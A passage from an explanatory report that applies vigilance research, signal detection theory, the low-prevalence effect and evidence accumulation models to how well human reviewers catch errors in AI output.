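| Sensitivity halves, to d′ = 1 for ordinary errors | 31% | 50% | 69% | 93% |

The catch rate for ordinary errors is almost the same in the last three rows, but the causes are very different. False alarms and blatant errors help distinguish them. False alarms fall by more than half with the higher criterion and nearly double with the lower sensitivity. A reviewer with the higher criterion still catches nearly all blatant errors, but a reviewer who isn't taking anything in is as likely to miss a blatant error as a faint one.

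When there is only one kind of error, lapses distort the measured d′ and c much as skipped checks do. The lapsing reviewer's hit rate of 67% and false-alarm rate of 13% convert to a d′ of about 1.6 and a c of about 0.35, although the reviewer's true sensitivity and criterion have not changed.

### Sixty years of argument about sensitivity

Researchers disagreed about these causes almost as soon as they began to measure them. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the field, describes two conflicting papers from 1963. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that the criterion rose but sensitivity did not fall, whereas Jane Mackworth and Martin Taylor found that sensitivity fell.

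Raja Parasuraman offered a way to reconcile such results in 1979. He found that sensitivity fell only when signals came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In one of his experiments, people listened for a slightly louder tone, and their sensitivity fell at 30 tones per minute but not at 15. When they listened for a tone inside a burst of noise, which didn't require remembering a standard, their sensitivity didn't fall at either speed. Their criterion for reporting a signal rose in all four conditions.

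In 1995, Judi See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions and found that losses of sensitivity were much more widespread than Parasuraman's rule implied. Thomson, Besner and Smilek objected in 2016 that many modern tasks produce too few false alarms to distinguish a loss of sensitivity from a higher criterion, so researchers can mistake the second for the first.

To test whether sensitivity really falls over time, researchers asked people to respond to the names of four-legged animals. In one group, some of the other words were lures, which named animals without four legs and drew more false alarms than the names of ordinary objects. Sensitivity seemed to fall when the analysis included all the words. When the researchers compared the targets only with the lures, sensitivity no longer fell, but the criterion still rose. Critics replied that the paper ignored much of the older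 evidence, and one experiment with words can't show that earlier losses of sensitivity were all illusory.

A reviewer's criterion can rise without fatigue. Angus Craig analysed 30 published studies in 1978 and concluded that people often start out expecting too many signals, then respond less as they learn how rare the signals are. Practice sessions may encourage this, because they usually contain more signals than the real task. If half of a new reviewer's training examples contained errors, the reviewer might likewise become less suspicious during the first hour of real work, even if fully alert.

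### Separating the causes

Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani (2021) found a better way to separate the causes by varying the signal's strength. *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* reports their experiment with 99 young adults. A psychometric curve plots how often people report a signal against its strength, and is usually S-shaped. A higher criterion shifts the curve towards stronger signals. Lower sensitivity makes it less steep, and lapses lower its top, because people start to miss even very strong signals.

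McCarley and Yamani compared the curves from the beginning and end of the task and found evidence for all three changes. Later work has mostly confirmed two of them. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms of Vigilance* reanalysed data from 553 people who reported the direction of arrows but had to respond differently when the central arrow was slightly out of line. According to *The vigilance decrement*, an apparent loss of sensitivity in those data was actually a rise in lapses. *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate* (Gyles, 2023) used an online task and also found a change in what people did during lapses.

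These were all visual tasks. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley used a task slightly closer to review in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*. They asked people to imagine watching a computer network for attacks. Every 1.5 seconds for 12 minutes, four three-digit numbers appeared. The numbers were around 490 for normal activity and around 510 for an attack, with a lot of overlap, and 20% of the displays were attacks. People had to judge the four numbers together and press a key if they suspected an attack.

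The researchers modelled the probability of an alarm as:

P(alarm) = (1 − φ) × Φ((R − κ)/τ) + φ × π

Here φ is the lapse rate, R is the average of the four numbers, κ is the cut-off above which the person raises an alarm, τ is the typical error in their estimate of R, and π is the chance that they press the key during a lapse. On an attentive trial, the person compares their estimate of R with κ. During a lapse, the numbers on the screen don't affect their response.

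| | First 4 minutes | Last 4 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse rate (φ) | 5% | 7% |
| Chance of an alarm during a lapse (π) | 70% | 56% |
| Error in estimating the average (τ) | 8.7 | 8.0 |
| Cut-off (κ) | 498.6 | 498.6 |

People lapsed more often, but also got slightly better at estimating the average, perhaps through practice. Their calculated d′ when attentive was about 1.51 in the first four minutes and 1.56 in the last four. The two changes partly cancelled out, and the share of attacks detected fell by only about one percentage point, which could be chance. Depletion and resource control both predict that sensitivity will fall as less attention goes to the task, so neither easily explains the improvement.

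The values of π are surprising because they imply that people pressed the key in more than half of their lapses. If the reviewer in the earlier example lapsed on 20% of outputs and rejected 56% of those, they would catch 79% of ordinary errors and wrongly reject 24% of correct outputs. The damage from a lapse therefore depends on what the reviewer does without thinking, which is probably to accept again after a long run of acceptances.

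The experiment may also understate the decline. Gyles and colleagues excluded 20 of their 200 participants, whose d′ was below 0.25 in at least one of the three four-minute blocks. They wanted to remove people who had misunderstood the task, but the rule could also have removed people who began well and then stopped paying attention.

### How ACT-R produces a lapse

ACT-R, the theory used earlier to model fading memories, also offers an account of how lapses arise. Glenn Gunzelmann and colleagues (2009) developed this account to explain why people who haven't slept sometimes fail to react to a light for half a second or more.

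In ACT-R, thinking proceeds in cycles of about 50 milliseconds. In each cycle, every possible action, such as "read the next word", gets a score equal to its utility (a measure of how useful the action has been) plus random noise. The person takes the action with the highest score, but only if that score exceeds a threshold. Fatigue lowers the utilities, so in some cycles no score exceeds the threshold and the person does nothing, which Gunzelmann and colleagues call a microlapse.

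One microlapse is too short to notice, but several in a row make a visible gap. With a single possible action of utility U, a threshold T and noise of size s, the chance that a cycle fails is:

P(failure) = 1/(1 + exp((U − T)/s))

The table assumes s = 0.5. A half-second gap needs ten failures in a row.

| Utility compared with the threshold | Chance that one cycle fails | Chance of ten failures in a row |
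|---|---|---|
| 1.0 above | 12% | Practically zero |
| Equal | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.7 below | 80% | 11% |

A steady loss of utility can therefore have almost no visible effect for a while and then quickly produce long gaps. In the full model, each failure also lowers the utilities slightly, which makes another failure more likely. Bella Veksler and Gunzelmann (2018) extended the standard 10-minute reaction-time test to 35 minutes and found that the same mechanism could explain the effects of both sleep loss and time spent on the task.

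The model is more precise than most theories of vigilance, but it explains slow reactions better than missed errors in text. Someone who freezes for half a second may miss a flash of light, but a wrong dose in a letter will still be there when they recover. They would miss it only if they kept moving their eyes, or clicked "accept", without processing the words. ACT-R could represent this as a habit whose utility stays above the threshold after the utility of careful reading has dropped below it. Nobody seems to have fitted such a model to people reviewing AI output.

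### From watching signals to reviewing AI output

Attention should decline less when people review AI output than in most vigilance experiments, because reviewers can usually set their own pace and reread passages, and the material varies. An experiment by Jack Adams and a colleague, described in *Experimental Studies of Human Vigilance* (Adams, 1963), suggests that these differences could matter a great deal. People watched six symbols on a simulated air-defence display for three hours, looking for a letter G that changed to an F. Each change stayed on the screen for 20 seconds, and people caught virtually all of them. They responded more slowly as time went on, but slowed less if they had to make a simple decision about each change.

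Adams concluded that the decrement probably mattered little in practice for most systems of this kind. His result gives some reason to expect tired reviewers to slow down before they start to miss more, if they have time. But the F in his task was easy to recognise once someone looked at it, whereas a reviewer can look straight at a silent error without recognising it. A reviewer with a quota may also be unable to slow down.

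Reading mammograms is similar to reviewing AI output, because radiologists work at their own pace and look for something rare and hard to see. In a trial in England, Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) studied the mammograms of about 1.19 million women. Two people read each batch, either in the same order or in opposite orders. If readers miss many more cancers towards the end of a batch, opposite orders should find more cancers overall, because the two readers will be at their worst on different women. The detection rates were 0.88% with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order, so time on the task seems to have made little difference. But the median batch contained only 35 cases, so the trial is weaker evidence about reviewers who work through hundreds of outputs.

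*Vigilance and Sustained Attention*, a set of study notes, describes an experiment by Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) in which people monitored an automated engine display in a simulated aircraft for a single failure during a half-hour session. People who also had to steer and manage fuel were more likely to notice a failure in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. People who only monitored the engine did equally well in both periods. A programmer who supervises an agent while answering messages may resemble the multitasking group more than someone who reviews one report at a time does.

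Parasuraman found that people lost sensitivity when items came quickly and had to be compared with something held in memory. This suggests that review is riskier for someone who approves an agent's command every two seconds, checking each against a remembered list of forbidden actions, than for someone who spends ten minutes comparing a report with a source on the same screen. However, this extrapolates from experiments with tones and lights, and See and colleagues found many exceptions to the rule when they combined a larger set of studies.

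No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure how well people detect AI errors at different points in a long session. In the coding-agent experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught more silent defects in the second round than in the first, but they had seen their results in between and had learned to expect traps. The experiment was also not designed to detect a slow decline, since each participant completed only six tasks.

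In the researchers' interviews, some people also described carrying on a conversation with an AI without really thinking about its content. That could fit resource control, or opportunity cost for those who had relaxed on purpose. But the interviews don't show whether people became less careful the longer they worked.

It is also hard to tell from review logs whether reviewers' attention is fading. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes tracking whether people disagree with an agent less often over time. A decline could be a sign of fading attention, but disagreement would also fall if the agent improved or if people had started out too suspicious.

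A drop in time per output is just as ambiguous. A reviewer who takes 90 seconds per output in the first hour and 40 in the third may be skimming, or may have learned where to look. Rejecting an output can also take longer than accepting it, as it did in the study of AI-written assertions, so a reviewer who catches fewer errors would get faster even if they read just as carefully.

A fair test would give reviewers the same outputs in different random orders, so that each error came early for some people and late for others. It would need to last well over half an hour, include errors ranging from subtle to obvious, and withhold feedback until the end. If people missed more of the obvious errors late in the session, lapses in attention would be the likely cause. If they still caught those but missed more of the subtle ones, the number of false alarms would help show whether they had become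 less suspicious or less able to tell errors from correct output.

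## Rare errors: where reviewers look and when they stop

A reviewer who stays alert through a whole session can still miss errors because they are rare. People overlook a target more often when it seldom appears, even if it is just as visible, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Most of the evidence comes from image searches, such as checking luggage X-rays, so applying it to AI output is an extrapolation.

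### Missing what seldom appears

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of objects. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports that people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

Jeremy Wolfe's Scientific American article *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes a version of the search task that used luggage. Volunteers missed about 20% of guns and knives when 20 of 40 bags contained one, and about 40% when 20 of 1,000 did. Searching 1,000 bags also took far longer, so the vigilance decrement may have caused some of the additional misses.

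Professionals show the effect too. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013), Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues gave new screeners five sets of bags, with threats common only in the fourth. According to Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners found a larger share of the threats in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. Practice could explain part of this, since the screeners had already completed three sets before the fourth.

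In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and nobody reported recognising a planted case. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session of about three hours. The last two rows of the table below convert the error rates to d′ and c.

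| | Clinic (about 1% with cancer) | Laboratory (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases called abnormal | 20% | 27% |
| d′ | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| c | 0.16 | −0.28 |

Of the 15 cancers the radiologists missed in the clinic, all six laboratory readers found seven, so the signs of those seven were visible. But the settings differed in more than the rarity of cancer, because neither misses nor false alarms could affect a patient in the laboratory. d′ was also lower in the clinic, which a change in criterion alone would not explain. If only the criterion had changed, the radiologists would have missed about 23% of the cancers there. Interruptions or hurried reading might account for the additional misses, or they could be due to chance, since the difference in false alarms was not statistically significant.

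*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* did not find the effect. Neither radiologists nor novices missed rare lesions at a higher rate than common ones, possibly because the task was easy enough that they made few errors of any kind.

The broadest evidence comes from *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), which combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The criterion was 1.8 standard deviations higher on average when targets were rare, while sensitivity hardly differed, and professionals did not differ detectably from novices. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects. The researchers also left out more than half of the eligible comparisons for lack of data.

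Each kind of error has its own prevalence. The Association for Psychological Science's report *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a luggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players' detection rate was 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% for items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Reviewers of an AI system that is wrong in 5% of its outputs could face the same problem. If the system's errors came in 50 equally common kinds, each kind would appear in 0.1% of outputs.

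Reviewers may be most likely to miss rare errors when those errors are vaguely defined. *How did I miss that* describes an experiment where people searched for specific objects and for anything in certain broad categories. When the category targets were the rarer ones, people missed 37.5% of them but only 5% of the specific objects. The difference disappeared when the category targets were four times as common as the specific ones. Misleading claims are more like the broad categories, and wrong dates are closer to the specific objects.

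### When a miss is the cheaper mistake

A higher criterion for rare errors can be sensible, as signal detection theory shows. Suppose that a share p of outputs is wrong, a miss costs m, a false alarm costs a, and correct decisions cost nothing. The reviewer gets an impression x of how wrong an output looks. Rejecting it is cheaper on average if:

p × f₁(x) × m > (1 − p) × f₀(x) × a

Here f₁(x) and f₀(x) are the heights of the bell curves for wrong and correct outputs at x. Dividing both sides leaves a ratio of the two heights, which has to exceed a number usually written β:

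f₁(x)/f₀(x) > β, where β = [(1 − p)/p] × (a/m)

β is the odds that an output is correct, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm relative to a miss. With peaks at −d′/2 and +d′/2 and a standard deviation of 1, the ratio of the heights works out at exp(d′x). Taking logarithms gives the value of x beyond which the reviewer should reject:

c = ln(β)/d′

The table applies this to a reviewer with d′ = 2.

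| Share of outputs that are wrong | Cost of a miss | Best c | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Same as a false alarm | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | Same as a false alarm | 1.10 | 54% | 2% |
| 2% | Same as a false alarm | 1.95 | 83% | 0.2% |
| 2% | 49 times a false alarm | 0 | 16% | 16% |

The reviewer in the third row misses five errors in six despite looking carefully at everything and making the best possible decisions. Out of 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong, this reviewer misses about 17 errors and rejects about 2 correct outputs. With c at zero, the reviewer would miss only 3 errors but would reject 156 correct outputs. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the first policy is much better, with 18 mistakes in total instead of 159. If a miss is 49 times as bad as rejecting a correct output, the second is better, with a weighted total of 311 instead of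 813.

A reviewer and an employer can easily disagree about which row they are in. Suppose colleagues complain whenever a reviewer sends back sound work, but nobody tells the reviewer about errors that got through. For the reviewer, sending back sound work and missing an error may be about equally bad. For the employer, whose customers encounter the errors, a miss may be 49 times as bad as sending back sound work. The reviewer's misses are then reasonable given the incentives, which a reminder to concentrate would not change. In Lijo's model, reviewers skip checks to save time, but here they miss errors even if checking takes no time.

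The formula also shows that review is close to useless when errors are rare and the reviewer can barely tell right from wrong, because rejecting things then does more harm than good. The programmers who judged AI-written assertions in Kaufman and Murali's study had a d′ of about 0.62. If 2% of the assertions had been wrong, and missing a wrong assertion had been as bad as rejecting a correct one, the best criterion would have been 6.3, which means accepting practically everything.

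People don't follow the formula closely, though. If a miss stays equally bad relative to a false alarm and d′ is 1.79, the best criterion rises by about 2.6 when prevalence falls from 50% to 1%. The radiologists' criterion rose by 0.44, about a sixth of that. People may adjust too little, or the radiologists may have cared far more about a miss when the patient was real. In the clinic they behaved as if a miss were about 80 times as bad as a false alarm, compared with 1.7 times in the laboratory.

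Incentives seem to have some influence. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal. But when reward and prevalence favored different targets, prevalence had the stronger effect. Wolfe doubts that people can overcome the prevalence effect just by telling themselves that the search is important. So raising the penalty for a miss may help, but probably by less than the formula predicts.

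### Two thresholds

The formula treats an output as a single impression, whereas a reviewer takes in a long report one statement at a time. *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) proposed what researchers now call the multiple-decision model. In this model, people use a criterion to decide whether each item that catches their attention is a target. If they decide it isn't, they either go on to another item or stop and answer "nothing here". The point at which they stop is the quitting threshold. When targets are rare, people want more evidence before they call something a target, and they give up sooner.

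A simpler explanation is that people make mistakes because they rush whichever answer they give most often. Wolfe and Van Wert tested this by putting a target in 98% of the bags, which should have made people say "yes" faster. It didn't, though people raised more false alarms. When the researchers varied prevalence over time, the criterion and the time people took to say "no" changed with it, while sensitivity and the time to say "yes" did not. Eye movements also fit the idea of quitting early. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people look at fewer objects per image when targets are rare.

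This example shows why the two thresholds matter separately. A report of 20 statements contains one error, which is equally likely to be in any of them. The reviewer's d′ for a single statement is 3. The numbers of statements read and the criteria are invented.

| Reviewer | Statements read | Criterion per statement | Errors found | Correct reports wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects errors | 18 | 0.5 | 76% | 34% |
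| Expects hardly any | 12 | 1.0 | 41% | 7% |
| Expects hardly any, but reads on | 18 | 1.0 | 62% | 11% |
| Expects hardly any, but flags readily | 12 | 0.5 | 50% | 24% |

Getting the second reviewer to read further raises the share of errors found by 21 percentage points, with few extra false alarms. Making that reviewer readier to flag raises it by only 9 points and more than triples false alarms. With other numbers, readier flagging could help more than further reading, but the two would still need different remedies. Requiring reviewers to mark each statement as read would affect when they stop reading, whereas a higher penalty for misses or a more accurate idea of the error rate would mainly affect how readily they flag. Neither kind of remedy can replace the other, because reviewers can't flag an error they never reach.

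Like skipped checks, early quitting can be hard to detect from accept and reject decisions alone. If the first two reviewers in the table reject a report whenever they flag anything in it, their decisions give d′ values of 1.40 and 1.35, even though the second reviewer leaves eight statements unread. The stable sensitivity that Caruso and colleagues found is therefore compatible with people quitting early.

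Slowing people down has had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the effect, including forced delays and searching in pairs. Only one helped people find more rare targets: short bursts of common targets with feedback, placed among the ordinary searches without feedback. Even that raised false alarms. Caruso and colleagues, on the other hand, cite an experiment in which forced delays did reduce the criterion shift. Someone who has to wait ten seconds before clicking "accept" may spend them reading the rest of the report, or just waiting. (The artificial targets in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) are another way to raise prevalence.)

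Early quitting may also matter less when a reviewer watches an agent work. A running log has no obvious last item, so the reviewer has no single moment to decide that the search is over. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) argues that people miss rare targets in moving displays because of an activation threshold (unrelated to activation in ACT-R), not a quitting threshold. If that is right, making reviewers search longer would help more with finished reports than with live monitoring.

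### Dividing attention between summary, sources and log

How much a reviewer reads matters less if they read the wrong thing. In the early 2000s, Christopher Wickens and colleagues developed a model called SEEV to predict where pilots look. The name stands for salience (how much an area stands out), effort (how hard it is to get to), expectancy (how often the person expects something new there) and value (how much the information matters). In its simplest form, the pull of each area is:

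pull = s × salience − ef × effort + ex × expectancy + v × value

The letters s, ef, ex and v are weights, and an area's share of attention is its pull divided by the total pull of all areas. Suppose a reviewer has an AI's summary on the screen, its sources behind links and its log in a separate window. The ratings below are invented and run from 0 to 3, and all the weights are 1.

| Area | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Pull | Share of attention |
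|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 60% |
| Sources | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 30% |
| Log | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 10% |

In this model, expectancy and value are good reasons to look somewhere, while salience and effort can draw people away from what matters. If only expectancy and value guided attention, the sources would get 40% of it, and the summary and the log 30% each. The reviewer in the example gives the summary 60% because it is prominent and takes no effort to open.

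Rare errors make the imbalance worse. If the reviewer has opened the sources and the log many times without finding anything surprising, expectancy for both might fall to 0. The summary would then get 75% of the attention, the sources 25% and the log none. But rarity doesn't make an error that shows up only in the log any less harmful.

SEEV fits the generic checking in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding-agent experiment, since the supplied example was in plain view and easy to rerun. But SEEV only describes how reviewers divide attention among places they have thought of, so it can't explain why someone fails to think of a particular test. It also predicts where people look, but not whether they understand what they see. Researchers choose the model's ratings and weights, so an experiment is a real test of the model only if they make those choices before recording anyone's eye movements.

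### After the first error

Finding one error can make another harder to find. Radiologists noticed this in the 1960s and called it "satisfaction of search" because they thought a reader who had found something was satisfied and stopped looking. In 1990, Kevin Berbaum and colleagues added artificial nodules to chest X-rays and found that radiologists missed more of the abnormalities that were already there. Later work showed that readers usually keep searching after the first find, so many psychologists now prefer the neutral name "subsequent search misses".

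Suppose an AI-written sales report has a wrong total and also leaves out a large refund. A reviewer who notices the wrong total might stop there, or carry on but keep the total in mind, which leaves less capacity for everything else. Or they might start looking for more faulty arithmetic, which won't help them notice a missing refund. Writing the first error down before reading on should help if it was occupying their memory, and a second pass to look for what's missing should help if they were only looking for more arithmetic errors.

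The loss is easy to underestimate because reviewers who find the first error tend to be the more careful ones. Suppose half of the reviewers catch 80% of errors and the other half catch 40%, so that overall they catch 60% of missing refunds. Even if finding the first error had no effect, reviewers who had found the wrong total would catch 67% of the missing refunds, since two-thirds of these reviewers would come from the careful half. If researchers instead measured 60% in this group, the result would match the overall rate, even though finding the first error had lowered the group's rate from 67%.

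In AI review, the damage also depends on what happens to the output. If a reviewer rejects the whole report because the total is wrong, the missing refund doesn't get through yet. It can get through later if the AI corrects the total and the reviewer checks only that correction. A reviewer who edits the report directly could let the missing refund through immediately.

Finding an error may distract a reviewer from the rest of the current output but make them more careful with the next one. The reviewer now has reason to think errors are more common, which should lower their criterion and make them search for longer.

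### When rarity makes people stricter

David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues found almost the reverse of the low-prevalence effect in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018). They showed people a long series of dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. When the researchers made blue dots rarer, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. When threatening faces or unethical research proposals became rarer, people likewise began to count milder cases as threatening or unethical. Warning people about the change in the dots, or paying them to be consistent, did not remove the effect.

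Feedback explains much of the contradiction. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people judged items one at a time. Rarity made people more reluctant to call an item a target when they got feedback, and more willing when they didn't. When targets are rare, feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there, so people learn how rare targets are. Without feedback, a person who keeps answering "no" may start to wonder whether they have the right idea of the target.

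The results differ a little when people search a whole scene or image. In experiments on road hazards and on cancerous blood cells, withholding feedback removed the reluctance but didn't make people reliably stricter. Across the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, the criterion shift was larger when people got feedback after every search. Only one publication had tested summaries after a block of searches, so it is unclear whether those have the same effect. Mackworth found that feedback given promptly reduced the vigilance decrement, so telling reviewers how they are doing could keep them alert but make them more reluctant to reject.

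When researchers exaggerated people's misses in the feedback on a mammogram task, people became too ready to report cancer, the opposite of the usual effect. This supports the idea that feedback works by changing what people believe about the number of targets and their own mistakes.

Reviewers of AI output often get little feedback, so they might become stricter as the AI improves. That seems most likely for faults without a clear boundary, such as "overconfident" or "misleading". A reviewer who has stopped seeing serious exaggeration might begin to flag mild enthusiasm, and a manager who counted the flags could wrongly conclude that the AI had not improved. A date is either right or wrong, so reviewers have much less room to widen what they count as an error. The same reviewer could therefore become fussier about tone while missing more of the wrong dates.

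### From pictures to AI errors

von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, studied prevalence in people working with AI, but they varied the prevalence of diseases in the AI's training data, not how often the AI was wrong. In their experiment, 46 people decided whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, then saw an AI's advice and could change their minds. One version of the AI had learned from balanced data and the other from data with too many dengue cases. The skewed version made it harder for people to rely on the AI only when it was right, and it reinforced their tendency to neglect how common each disease is. The best criterion depends on knowing how common errors are, so it is a concern that skewed advice can distort people's sense of what is common. But the study doesn't show whether people miss more AI errors when those errors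 are rare.

Errors were common in the experiments on AI-written code, where two thirds of the coding agent's solutions and about half of the assertions were wrong. If the low-prevalence effect carries over, reviewers of a more reliable AI would catch a smaller share of similar errors. As a rough estimate, if Kaufman and Murali's programmers raised their criterion by 0.44, as the radiologists did between the laboratory and the clinic, they would catch 32% of the wrong assertions instead of 49%, and reject 14% of the correct ones instead of 26%.

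## Judging an output when the AI's answer is already in view

A reviewer who has found the relevant evidence usually weighs it with the AI's answer still on the screen. Signal detection theory can describe how seeing the answer shifts the reviewer's sensitivity or criterion, but it doesn't account for how long the judgement takes. Evidence accumulation models use both the decision and its timing, so they give researchers more information about how advice affects people. Most of the experiments that follow used simulated decision aids, and only the one on confirmation bias tested people on a language model's answers.

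### A race between "accept" and "reject"

In an evidence accumulation model, a person gathers evidence for each possible response until one of them has enough. One of the simplest versions is the linear ballistic accumulator, which Scott Brown and Andrew Heathcote published in 2008. Applied to a reviewer, it has one running total for "accept" and another for "reject". Each total begins at a start point and rises steadily at its own rate, and the first to reach its threshold decides the response:

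time needed = (threshold − start point)/rate

Reading the display and pressing the key add a little time. The start points and rates also vary randomly between decisions, so the same reviewer may catch one error and later miss a similar one.

The start point is how far a reviewer leans towards a response before looking at the evidence. In *Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild*, Boag, Strickland and colleagues (2022) interpret the rate as depending on how clear the evidence is and how much attention the person gives it. They interpret the threshold as a measure of caution, because a person with a higher threshold needs more evidence before responding.

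Suppose an output is wrong. The "accept" and "reject" totals both start at 2 and have a threshold of 10. "Accept" rises by 1.6 a second, and "reject" rises by 2.

| What changes | "Accept" would take | "Reject" would take | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.0 s | 4.0 s | Caught after 4.0 s |
| "Accept" starts at 5 | 3.1 s | 4.0 s | Missed after 3.1 s |
| "Accept" rises by 2.5 a second | 3.2 s | 4.0 s | Missed after 3.2 s |
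| "Reject" rises by only 1.7 a second | 5.0 s | 4.7 s | Caught after 4.7 s |
| "Reject" rises by only 1.25 a second | 5.0 s | 6.4 s | Missed after 5.0 s |
| "Accept" starts at 5, but both thresholds are 20 | 9.4 s | 9.0 s | Caught after 9.0 s |

Three of these changes produce the same miss at different speeds. Anything that pushes "accept" forward makes the miss quicker. Anything that holds "reject" back leaves the miss as slow as an ordinary acceptance, and delays the catches that still happen. In the last row, extra caution gives the evidence time to overcome a head start. (Lowering the "accept" threshold by 3 would have the same effect as starting it 3 higher, since only the distance between them matters.)

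### How advice affects the race

Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues (2021), in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, fitted this model to the decisions of 24 people, who each made 2,400 over two days. For each decision, participants had 8 seconds to judge whether two aircraft on crossing paths would come within five nautical miles of each other. They made half of the decisions without help. For the other half, an aid that was right 90% of the time showed its answer beside the aircraft.

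| | By hand, on matched cases | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the aid was right | 89% | 94% |
| Time for a correct decision when the aid was right | 2.03 s | 2.08 s |
| Accuracy when the aid was wrong | 89% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision when the aid was wrong | 2.02 s | 2.48 s |

In 1,000 decisions, the aid would prevent about 45 mistakes in the 900 cases it got right and cause about 16 in the 100 it got wrong. People using the aid would be about 92% accurate, compared with 89% for people alone and 90% for the aid alone. The participants who gained most from right advice also tended to lose most from wrong advice (a correlation of 0.79), which suggests they differed mainly in how heavily they relied on the aid, and much less in how well they spotted its mistakes.

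Advice could affect the race between responses in two ways. With excitation, a verdict of "conflict" makes the total for "conflict" grow faster, as if the verdict were itself evidence. With inhibition, it makes the total for the opposite response grow more slowly. Strickland and colleagues found both, but inhibition was far larger and accounted for most of the aid's benefits and most of its harm. Thresholds hardly changed. The researchers also tried a version in which the advice gave one response a head start, but the data did not support it.

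Inhibition can't trigger a response by itself. A person whose "reject" total has slowed down still needs evidence from the aircraft before the "accept" total reaches its threshold, which is reassuring if the concern is that people accept without looking. But the slower "reject" total also means that someone can look straight at evidence against the AI and give it too little weight. An interface that only ensures they open the source wouldn't prevent that.

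The experiment may have encouraged this wary way of using advice. The penalty for wrongly accepting the aid's verdict was nine times the penalty for wrongly rejecting it. Participants didn't know the exact ratio, but the instructions warned them that wrongly accepting was much worse. They also learned of every mistake immediately, whereas reviewers of AI output seldom have such an incentive or such prompt feedback.

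For studies with too little data to fit the model, Strickland and colleagues suggest looking for its typical pattern: right advice improves accuracy, wrong advice reduces it, and people who resist wrong advice take longer than they would have without advice. Slow rejections alone are weak evidence for the model. Kaufman and Murali's programmers were also slower to reject assertions, but finding a counterexample takes time whether or not anything is inhibiting the urge to reject.

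### When an aid takes over

Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2022), in *Automated decision aids*, repeated the air-traffic task with aids that were right 75% or 95% of the time. People used the 75% aid mainly as an advisor. With the 95% aid, they accumulated evidence directly from its verdict, so they needed less evidence from the aircraft. Participants who trusted the aid more did this more, but the correlation doesn't show that trust was the cause.

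An AI's perceived reliability affects whether a reviewer checks its output at all, and may also affect how much contrary evidence they need to change their mind when they do. A very reliable AI would make few errors, but reviewers would be more inclined to accept each one.

That push isn't necessarily a mistake. Before a person looks at the aircraft, the odds that the aid is right are 3 to 1 if it is 75% reliable and 19 to 1 if it is 95% reliable, so a perfectly rational person would need stronger evidence to overrule the more reliable aid. To show that people defer too much, researchers need to know how well those people could have done by combining the aid's judgement with their own.

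### Worse than accepting everything

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, made that comparison in three experiments with 113 people, five of whom they excluded for poor unaided performance. Participants saw a picture of orange and blue dots, split only 52 to 48, and judged which colour was more common. A simulated aid gave its answer first, and the instructions correctly gave its accuracy as 93%.

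People got about 84% of the pictures right alone and about 90% with the aid, but they would have done better by accepting every verdict the aid gave. The table compares seven models of how a person's judgement could be combined with the aid's. The third column gives the d′ each model predicts for someone with an unaided d′ of 2 and no bias, using an aid with a d′ of 3. The last column gives the average difference between each model's predictions and people's actual performance across all three experiments.

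| Model | How the person combines the judgements | Predicted d′ | Compared with people's actual d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Averages the strength of both, giving more weight to the better judge | 3.61 | 1.00 too high |
| Uniform weighting | Averages the strength of both equally | 3.54 | 0.92 too high |
| Best contingent criterion | Wants more evidence before contradicting the aid, by exactly the right amount | 3.27 | 0.69 too high |
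| No/no | Answers "blue" only if both would | 3.09 | 0.46 too high |
| Best decides | Always follows the better judge | 3.00 | 0.29 too high |
| Probability matching | Follows the aid in 93% of disagreements, at random | 2.91 | 0.11 too high |
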